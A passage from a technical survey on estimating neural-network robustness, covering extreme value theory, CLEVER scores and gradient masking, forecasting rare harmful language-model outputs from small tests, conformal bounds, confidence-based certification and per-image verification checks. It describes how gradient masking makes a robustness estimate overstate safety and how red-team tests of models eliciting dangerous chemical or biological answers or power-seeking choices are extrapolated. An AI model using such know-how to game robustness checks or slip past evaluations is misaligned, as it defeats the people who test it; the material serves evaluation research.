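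The threshold u has to be low enough for the approximation to apply but high enough to leave enough values for the fit. The theorem describes what happens as u moves towards the end of the distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that the approximation is accurate for the lowest 5%. For example, if the log-normal fit for net_256x6 were exactly right, the local value of k would rise from 4.4 at the 5% quantile to 7.2 at the 0.1% quantile, so assuming a constant k would make the most fragile images look more fragile than they are. Repeating the fit with several thresholds shows whether the result depends heavily on the choice of u.

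The images must also be independent draws from one population, and their recorded values must be accurate near zero. The MNIST grid is too coarse there. It records a critical ε of 0.0029 as 0.001, which raises that image's contribution to the average from 2.3 to 3.4 when u is 0.03. A few more queries between 0.001 and 0.003 would fix this.

### CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies extreme value theory to one image at a time. Its CLEVER score estimates a perturbation size up to which an image has no adversarial examples, and works for networks far too large for a complete verifier.

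Let $g_j(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class j. If a perturbation of size ε can lower this difference by at most $L_j\varepsilon$ anywhere in a ball of radius R around the image, class j cannot overtake the correct class until ε reaches $g_j(x_0)/L_j$. This gives

$$\varepsilon^*\ \ge\ \min\Big(\min_j\frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j},\ R\Big)$$

For ℓ∞ perturbations, $L_j$ is the largest sum of absolute pixel slopes at any point in the ball. The linear approximation used earlier to explain the log-normal shape divides by this sum at the image itself. Dividing by $L_j$ instead gives a guarantee.

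$L_j$ is hard to find because an ImageNet image has about 150,000 input values and nobody can search the whole ball. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, calculated the size of the gradient at each point and kept the largest from each batch. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value, to these 500 maxima and used that value as the estimate of $L_j$. Using only 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score. For the ImageNet networks, each batch took between 3 and 9 seconds on one graphics processor.

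In every setting, a KS test failed to reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images. This only weakly supports the score, because the score depends only on the upper end of the distribution. Weng and colleagues also prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient takes only finitely many values, one for each region of inputs in which the same neurons are active. If the steepest region fills a tiny part of the ball, random points will almost certainly miss it, and it may be impossible to tell from the gradients in other regions that it exists.

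An attack showed that the CLEVER score was too high for 15% to 25% of images on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, depending on the target class, by finding adversarial examples closer than the score. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. These figures use the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance. With the ℓ∞ norm, no score on these three networks exceeded the distance to the adversarial example that the attack found, but scores could be very low. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ∞ scores averaged 0.002, while the smallest perturbations that an attack found averaged 0.018.

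In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) constructed a case in which the score fails completely. He took a fragile network and added a first step that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. This hardly changes the images, so the network stays fragile. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER then gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

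A staircase violates one of CLEVER's assumptions because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which satisfy the assumption. He could make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as small as he liked by narrowing the ramps. He wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and pointed out that rounding errors can also produce zero gradients unintentionally, without any warning to the user.

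Weng, Zhang and several of their co-authors replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score is for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore calculate the gradient as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. Masking no longer raised the average score for the most likely wrong class, which was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when the input was reduced to 3 bits per colour, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

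The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about and can replace. It doesn't offer a way to detect accidental masking, and the score remains an estimate even when the gradients are correct. CLEVER can help compare networks that no verifier can handle, but a robustness distribution should not mix its scores with proven lower bounds.

### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A developer can test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, while users may send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used extreme value theory to estimate how the worst queries in use would compare with the worst ones in a test. The researchers first replaced the yes-or-no result of each query with the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Like a critical ε, p measures how close an input comes to causing a failure,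 even if no failure occurs in the test.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harmful behavior can be missed by testing only one response per request. The language model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely output. When 10,000 responses were sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

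Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and use only the ten highest scores in the test. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, they assume that its logarithm is a straight line in the upper tail:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit the line to the ten points and extend it. The forecast for the highest score among n queries is the score at which the share falls to 1/n, so $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$.

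For example, suppose that −ln p is 20 for the query that only 1% of queries exceed, and 10 for the query that only 0.1% exceed. On the straight line, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The highest p would be about 2 in a billion among 100 queries and 5 in 100,000 among 1,000. The forecast for the highest p is about 0.7% among 10,000 queries and 8% among 100,000.

The same method would work for critical values, using −ln ε* as the score. The straight line then becomes the power law for the lower tail, with k = −a.

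For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 questions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability p that each of four Claude models would produce a specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p using all the test queries. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

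| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p, error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest p, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold, error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasting the highest p from the ten highest scores is often useful but occasionally fails badly. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

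Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the error for the highest p by 0.68 orders of magnitude when the estimate used the ten highest scores, but by only 0.08 when it used the log-normal fit. More data reduce random error, but they can't correct a curve with the wrong tail. The log-normal fit isn't always worse. When Jones and colleagues tested for misaligned choices, such as seeking power, and combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the log-normal fit had an average absolute error of 0.06, compared with 0.07 for the ten highest scores.

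These experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the test queries came from the same distribution as the later ones. They also mostly used the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, because it is quick to calculate. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any harmful response. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight the results, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that the estimates also accurately predict the worst case on unseen queries.

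Forecasts from the ten highest scores can also be consistently too low. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that each of 11 language models begins its response with an offensive word, using real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecasts underestimated the highest probability for all 11 models.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace forecast errors to several causes. With the usual fitting method, chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the tail isn't a straight line on the chosen scale, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous errors occur when the test contains no example of a rare but risky kind of input.

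Since no forecasting method can recover information that the sample lacks, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the small set and penalise the model for the forecast's errors on the large one. They allow only changes that lower an input's risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to avoid rare traps in a simulated maze.

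## What can be said about one particular unseen image

If 95% of the images in a population withstand ε = 0.02, a randomly drawn image has a 95% chance of withstanding it, but any particular image either does or doesn't. Measurements of other images can support a probabilistic prediction about a new one, and easily obtained information about the new image, such as its class or the network's confidence, can improve that prediction.

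### A lower bound for the next image

Suppose a researcher has measured 99 images and the next one is exchangeable with them. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1, the least robust, to 100. Let $\varepsilon_{(5)}$ be the fifth-smallest of the 99 measured values. The new image falls below it only if its own rank is 5 or lower, so

$$P(\varepsilon^*_{\text{new}}>\varepsilon_{(5)})=1-\frac{5}{100}=0.95$$

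For n measured images and the k-th smallest value, the same counting gives

$$P(\varepsilon^*_{\text{new}}\ge\varepsilon_{(k)})\ge 1-\frac{k}{n+1}$$

and this also holds when some values are equal. With only 19 images, the smallest value is already a 95% bound. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe in its general form. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

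If the 99 values are lower bounds from a verifier, the result still holds, because the new image's true critical ε is at least as large as the value the verifier would give it. If they come from an attack, the result applies only to the value the same attack would give for the new image.

The 95% is an average over the draw of the 99 images and the draw of the new one. The share of the population below $\varepsilon_{(5)}$ depends on the sample. It lies between 1.7% and 10% in 95% of samples and exceeds 5% in about 44% of them. A researcher who wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of the population lies above the bound has to use the second-smallest of the 99 values instead.

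So far, every new image gets the same bound. A rough prediction of an image's critical ε can make the bound specific to that image. The prediction could be g, the linear approximation from the discussion of log-normal shapes, which divides the score difference by the total pixel slope. The researcher computes the ratio $\varepsilon^*/g$ for each of the 99 measured images and takes the fifth-smallest, say 0.6. The bound for a new image is then 0.6 times its g, which gives 0.03 for an image with g = 0.05 and 0.006 for one with g = 0.01. Computing g takes a fraction of a second. As Barber and colleagues explain for the general method, the 95% guarantee holds however bad the prediction is, and a bad prediction only makes the bounds too low to be useful.

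### Groups hidden in the average

Barber and colleagues illustrate the weakness of such averages with a doctor who predicts how a drug will change each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions can be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more often for the others. Similarly, a bound that fails for 5% of images could fail for every night-time photograph if those make up 5% of the images, or for half of them if they make up 10%.

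Ideally, the bound would hold with 95% probability for each individual image, where the probability is over the random choice of the measured sample alone. Barber and colleagues restate a known proof that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. The sample almost certainly contains no copy of the new image, so the measured values would be the same whether its critical ε were large or tiny. To hold in both cases, the bound must be zero at least 95% of the time. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several later attempts to guarantee something weaker, including one by Zhang and Candès that assumes the prediction errors follow a mixture of distributions.

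This proof lets critical values vary slightly more freely than they really can. Suppose one image has critical value $\varepsilon^*$ and a second image differs from it by at most d in every pixel. The ball of radius $\varepsilon^*-d$ around the second image lies inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon^*$ around the first, so the second image's critical ε is at least $\varepsilon^*-d$. Measuring one image therefore gives a lower bound for its near-copies. But two handwritten digits usually differ by almost 1 in some pixel, where one has ink and the other has none, while typical critical values on conventionally trained MNIST networks are below 0.1. The bound is therefore negative, and so useless, for practically every new digit.

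A weaker requirement is that the bound hold for 95% of the images in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. The obvious way to meet it is to use a 99.5% bound for the whole population, since failures on 0.5% of all images can make up at most 5% of such a group. With 199 measured images, this means using the smallest value instead of the tenth-smallest. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method does substantially better.

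Considering only groups of similar images doesn't help much. If a group consists of all images within some straight-line distance of a central one, the same limit applies, under a slightly stronger version of the requirement, until the number of measured images reaches about half the number of pixels (up to 391 images for MNIST).

A researcher can, however, get guarantees for a few groups defined in advance by applying the conformal bound to each group separately. A 95% bound requires at least 19 images per group. For ten digits that is 190 images, or about 670 processor hours at the MNIST average.

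### The digit in the image

Whether such groups are worth the effort depends on how much they differ. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured these differences for the ten digits on three of the conventionally trained MNIST networks: net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024. They drew 100 random test images and 100 random training images of each digit and compared every pair of digits with a KS test.

On test images, the published p-values show a significant difference in robustness for 107 of the 135 pairs of digits (36 of 45 for relu_4_1024, 33 for net and 38 for net_256x4). If the digits had been equally robust, chance would have produced about seven significant differences. For net, however, the test found no significant difference between 2 and any of the digits 3, 4, 5 and 6.

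The invented mixture from the discussion of log-normal fits, with class medians of 0.03 and 0.09, shows how much knowing an image's class can help. The 5% quantile of the whole population is 0.018. Images from the fragile classes fall below it 10% of the time and images from the robust classes almost never do, so the average of 5% is wrong for both. Calculated separately, the 5% quantiles are 0.016 for the fragile classes and 0.047 for the robust ones, so knowing that an image is from a robust class raises the bound by a factor of 2.6.

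In practice, the user knows the class the network predicted but not the correct class. These are the same for every correctly classified image, so the user can choose the group by the predicted class. The bound doesn't apply if the prediction is wrong.

The group bounds have to come from the same network. When Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared three networks on test images of one digit at a time, the networks differed significantly in all 30 comparisons, and one network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit. Training images are also a poorer substitute for test images when each digit is considered separately, as the two sets differed significantly in 8 of the 30 combinations of network and digit.

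They also examined which wrong answer a perturbation can produce. For about a hundred test images of the digit 9, they determined separately for each other digit t the largest ε at which no perturbation turns the 9 into a t. The ordinary critical ε is the smallest of these nine values:

$$\varepsilon^*=\min_{t}\varepsilon^*_t$$

The distributions for different target digits differed significantly in 92 of 108 comparisons. These differences matter when some mistakes are far more harmful than others. For example, misreading a 130 km/h sign as 120 km/h is safer than misreading it as a stop sign. A user who worries only about the stop sign can use the value for that target, which is never lower than the critical ε and may be much higher.

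### Results from other networks

An image's critical ε on one network is also a clue to its critical ε on another. Bosman and colleagues' rank correlations between pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, mentioned earlier, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Pairs with similar architectures tended to have higher correlations. For example, the correlation between relu_6_100 and relu_6_200 was 0.82 on training images and 0.68 on test images. Between relu_3_50 and relu_9_200, it was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images.

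Bosman and colleagues suggest that training makes networks similarly robust on the images they were all trained on, and less so on others. The lower figure is therefore the relevant one for a new image.

A correlation of 0.39 narrows the prediction very little. If the critical values for the two networks are jointly log-normal, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, knowing an image's value on one network reduces the standard deviation of the prediction for the other by only 9%. For an image of average robustness on the first network, the 95% lower bound rises from 44% to 47% of the second network's median. With a correlation of 0.72, the highest for any pair on test images, the bound rises to 57%.

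The correlation is more useful for finding images to examine more closely. Under the same assumptions, an image at the 5% quantile of one network has a 14% chance of falling below the 5% quantile of the other, almost three times the usual 5%. But this requires a measurement of the image on the first network, which takes about as long as measuring it on the second. The method therefore suits developers who replace a network and still have the old measurements, and it can't help with an unseen image.

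### The network's confidence

Confidence takes no extra computation, because the network produces it with every answer. The usual measure is the largest class score after the scores are converted into positive numbers that add up to 1. A perturbation has to change the scores more to overturn a confident answer, so one would expect confident answers to be more robust.

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues give each new image a lower bound on its robustness that depends on the network's confidence. Their method starts with a "local robustness oracle", any procedure, such as a verifier or an attack, that takes an image x and returns a distance r(x) to the nearest image the network classifies differently. Each image can then be plotted as a point in a plane using r(x) and the network's confidence c(x), however many pixels or classes there are.

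For any robustness ρ and confidence κ, the troublesome images are those with r(x) < ρ and c(x) ≥ κ, which occupy a corner of the plane. The researcher wants a sample large enough to contain at least one image from every such corner that holds a share γ or more of the population. Learning theorists call a sample with this property an ε-net. (They write the share as ε, but here ε is the perturbation size.) If no image in such a sample falls in a given corner, that corner holds less than γ of the population.

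The required sample size depends on how flexible the regions are, which the VC dimension measures. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the regions pick out every possible subset of them. For these corners it is 2. Two points can be placed so that one corner contains neither, another only the first, another only the second, and another both. No three points can be arranged this way, because any corner that contains the most robust and the least confident of them also contains the third.

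For VC dimension d, a random sample of size s is a net with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$s\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\gamma\ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+d\,\ln(2s)-\ln\big(1-e^{-s\gamma/8}\big)\Big)$$

Because s appears on both sides of the inequality, a computer has to search for the smallest value that satisfies it. In one setting, γ is 0.0025, d is 2, and δ is 0.005, which is half of the 1% overall risk of error that the researchers accept. For s = 31,635, the right-hand side is about 31,634, so 31,635 images are enough. With γ = 0.0001, the method needs 989,534 images.

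An empty corner limits a joint probability, that of an image being both confident and fragile. This can be small merely because few images reach the confidence κ. The user has an image with that confidence in hand and needs the conditional probability, so the researcher divides by the share of images that are at least that confident. If this share is at least $p_{\min}$, then

$$P(r(X)<\rho\mid c(X)\ge\kappa)=\frac{P(r(X)<\rho,\ c(X)\ge\kappa)}{P(c(X)\ge\kappa)}<\frac{\gamma}{p_{\min}}$$

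With γ = 0.0025 and $p_{\min}$ = 0.05, the limit is 5%. The other half of the accepted risk covers estimating, from the same sample, which confidence levels are common enough. The method gives no conditional guarantee for higher levels.

To apply the result to a new image, the researcher takes as its bound the smallest robustness among all sampled images that are at least as confident. The 5% limit still applies to all images at or above that confidence level as a group, and the new image is at the bottom of that range, where robustness is probably lowest. A separate result shows that if the bound takes m different values as confidence varies, the procedure as a whole fails for less than mγ of the population, which is 3.75% for 15 values and γ = 0.0025.

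Covering every combination of robustness and network confidence at once takes 31,635 measurements. Fixing ten ranges of network confidence in advance and measuring 135 images in each takes 1,350. With 99% statistical confidence, at most 5% of the images in each range are then less robust than the least robust image measured there. The guarantee for a new image comes only from images with similar network confidence.

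### How well the confidence bounds held

Blohm and colleagues tested their method on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, half of them trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. They computed the bounds from held-out images and checked them on 10,000 test images. For each confidence level, they calculated what share of the test images at or above that level fell below its bound. The table lists the largest of these shares as "violations". auto_LiRPA is an incomplete verifier.

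| Network | Training | Oracle | Limit | Violations, worst case | Runs that passed | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | standard | auto_LiRPA | 5% | 0% | 25 of 25 | 8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 5% | 0.13% | 25 of 25 | 8 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | standard | auto_LiRPA | 5% | 0% | 15 of 15 | 245 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | TRADES | auto_LiRPA | 5% | 0.34% | 13 of 15 | 246 |
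| MNIST, fully connected | standard | PGD | 1% | 0.02% | 25 of 25 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | TRADES | PGD | 1% | 1.65% | 19 of 25 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | standard | PGD | 1% | 0.14% | 17 of 25 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | TRADES | PGD | 1% | 0.15% | 25 of 25 | 133 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | standard | PGD | 1% | 0% | 25 of 25 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | TRADES | PGD | 1% | 1.70% | 22 of 25 | 308 |

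Altogether, 211 of 230 runs passed. Some failed even though their violations were below the limit, because a run also had to pass a check on the total number of violations. This check seems too strict for auto_LiRPA. It allowed 10 violations per value of the bound, but 10,000 × 0.0025 is 25, and the two failed ConvBig runs would also pass with that limit. Five of the six failures for the fully connected MNIST network came from a single held-out set, which may have been unrepresentative.

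The choice of oracle changes what the guarantee means. Bounds from auto_LiRPA also hold for the true critical ε, though they may be much too low. A bound of 0.03 from PGD means only that PGD would rarely find a counterexample closer than 0.03 to a new image of that confidence. A better attack might find one at 0.01. The experiments couldn't show this because Blohm and colleagues also used PGD to measure the test images.

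The samples were also less informative than you would expect from their size. Each held-out set contained a fifth of the training data, which is 12,000 images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Blohm and colleagues reached 989,534 images by adding random noise to these, which makes roughly 80 to 100 copies of each. The formula requires independent draws from the population, and copies of one image are no more independent than digits by one writer. Even 10,000 independent images without a failure would only limit the failure share to 0.03% at one threshold, three times the γ of 0.01% in these experiments.

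The noise changes the population as well. If no event differs in probability by more than Λ between the sampled population and the real one, the limit becomes

$$\frac{\gamma+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}$$

In the auto_LiRPA setting, a Λ of 0.01 raises it from 5% to 31%. In the PGD setting, where $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, the same Λ makes the denominator zero, so no guarantee remains. The good results on test images are therefore better evidence for the method than the formal guarantee.

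### Checking each image as it arrives

None of these bounds protects against an image that somebody has already tampered with, because such an image isn't a random draw from the population. Liu and colleagues deal with this by running a verifier on every incoming image and rejecting those with unusually low values. On a convolutional MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.6%, they tried several thresholds on 100 random images of each kind. "FGSM" and "C&W" are adversarial images from a fast attack with ε = 0.1 and from a stronger attack that looks for the smallest harmful change:

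| Threshold | Correctly classified, rejected | Misclassified, rejected | FGSM, rejected | C&W, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 48% | 59% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 4% | 80% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 16% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A conformal bound is a natural way to set the threshold. If the threshold is the fifth-smallest of 99 values from correctly classified images, the check will reject about 5% of future correctly classified images.

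The check worked much less well on CIFAR-10. For a network with 74% accuracy, correctly classified images and FGSM images had the same average value, 0.0017. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy. Their more elaborate check, which also tests whether recent values still look normally distributed, failed to detect adversarial images mixed in random order with genuine ones.

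If an image passes the simple check, no attack within the verified limit has changed the network's answer, whatever population the image came from. Suppose the verifier shows that changing each pixel by up to 0.01 can't alter the answer. If an attacker has already changed each pixel by at most 0.01, the original image lies inside the verified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer.

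Larger changes can still succeed, but the check increases the size of the change an attacker needs. The network gives the right answer throughout a ball of radius $\varepsilon^*$ around the original. To pass a check at threshold τ with a wrong answer, the tampered image needs a ball of radius τ around it in which the answer is wrong throughout. The two balls can't overlap, so the attacker has to change some pixel by more than $\varepsilon^*+\tau$. If the original has a critical ε of 0.04 and the threshold is 0.01, some pixel has to change by more than 0.05.

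This method still requires measuring each image, but each measurement takes little time. A fixed threshold needs one query instead of a search. Liu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier that took about a quarter of a second per query on this network, whereas a complete verifier took 11 seconds per query on a network with only about 100 neurons. The incomplete verifier's values can be far below the true critical ε, so it will reject some images that are robust.

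### When the image itself has to be measured

A bank might use a network to read handwritten amounts on cheques. The robustness distribution is all it needs to choose between two networks, or to estimate how many of a year's cheques a network could misread after a small perturbation. The distribution is not enough for judging a single cheque for a very large sum. The person who submitted it may have altered the image or picked the most fragile of many, and in either case the cheque is not a random draw. Even without an attacker, a 5% risk that is acceptable on average may be far too high for this payment.

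The bank should then verify the digits on that cheque. It doesn't need their critical values, only whether each digit is robust at the largest perturbation the bank considers realistic. An attack and an incomplete verifier can often settle this within seconds, because the attack finds a counterexample or the verifier finds a proof. Only the remaining digits need the complete verifier, which takes about 18 minutes per query on the small MNIST networks. If it runs out of time, an employee should read the amount, because the robustness of 95% of other digits doesn't prove that this one is robust. It is sensible for an employee to read the amount of a large payment even if the proof succeeds, since the network may have misread the digit and give the same wrong answer under every perturbation up to that size.
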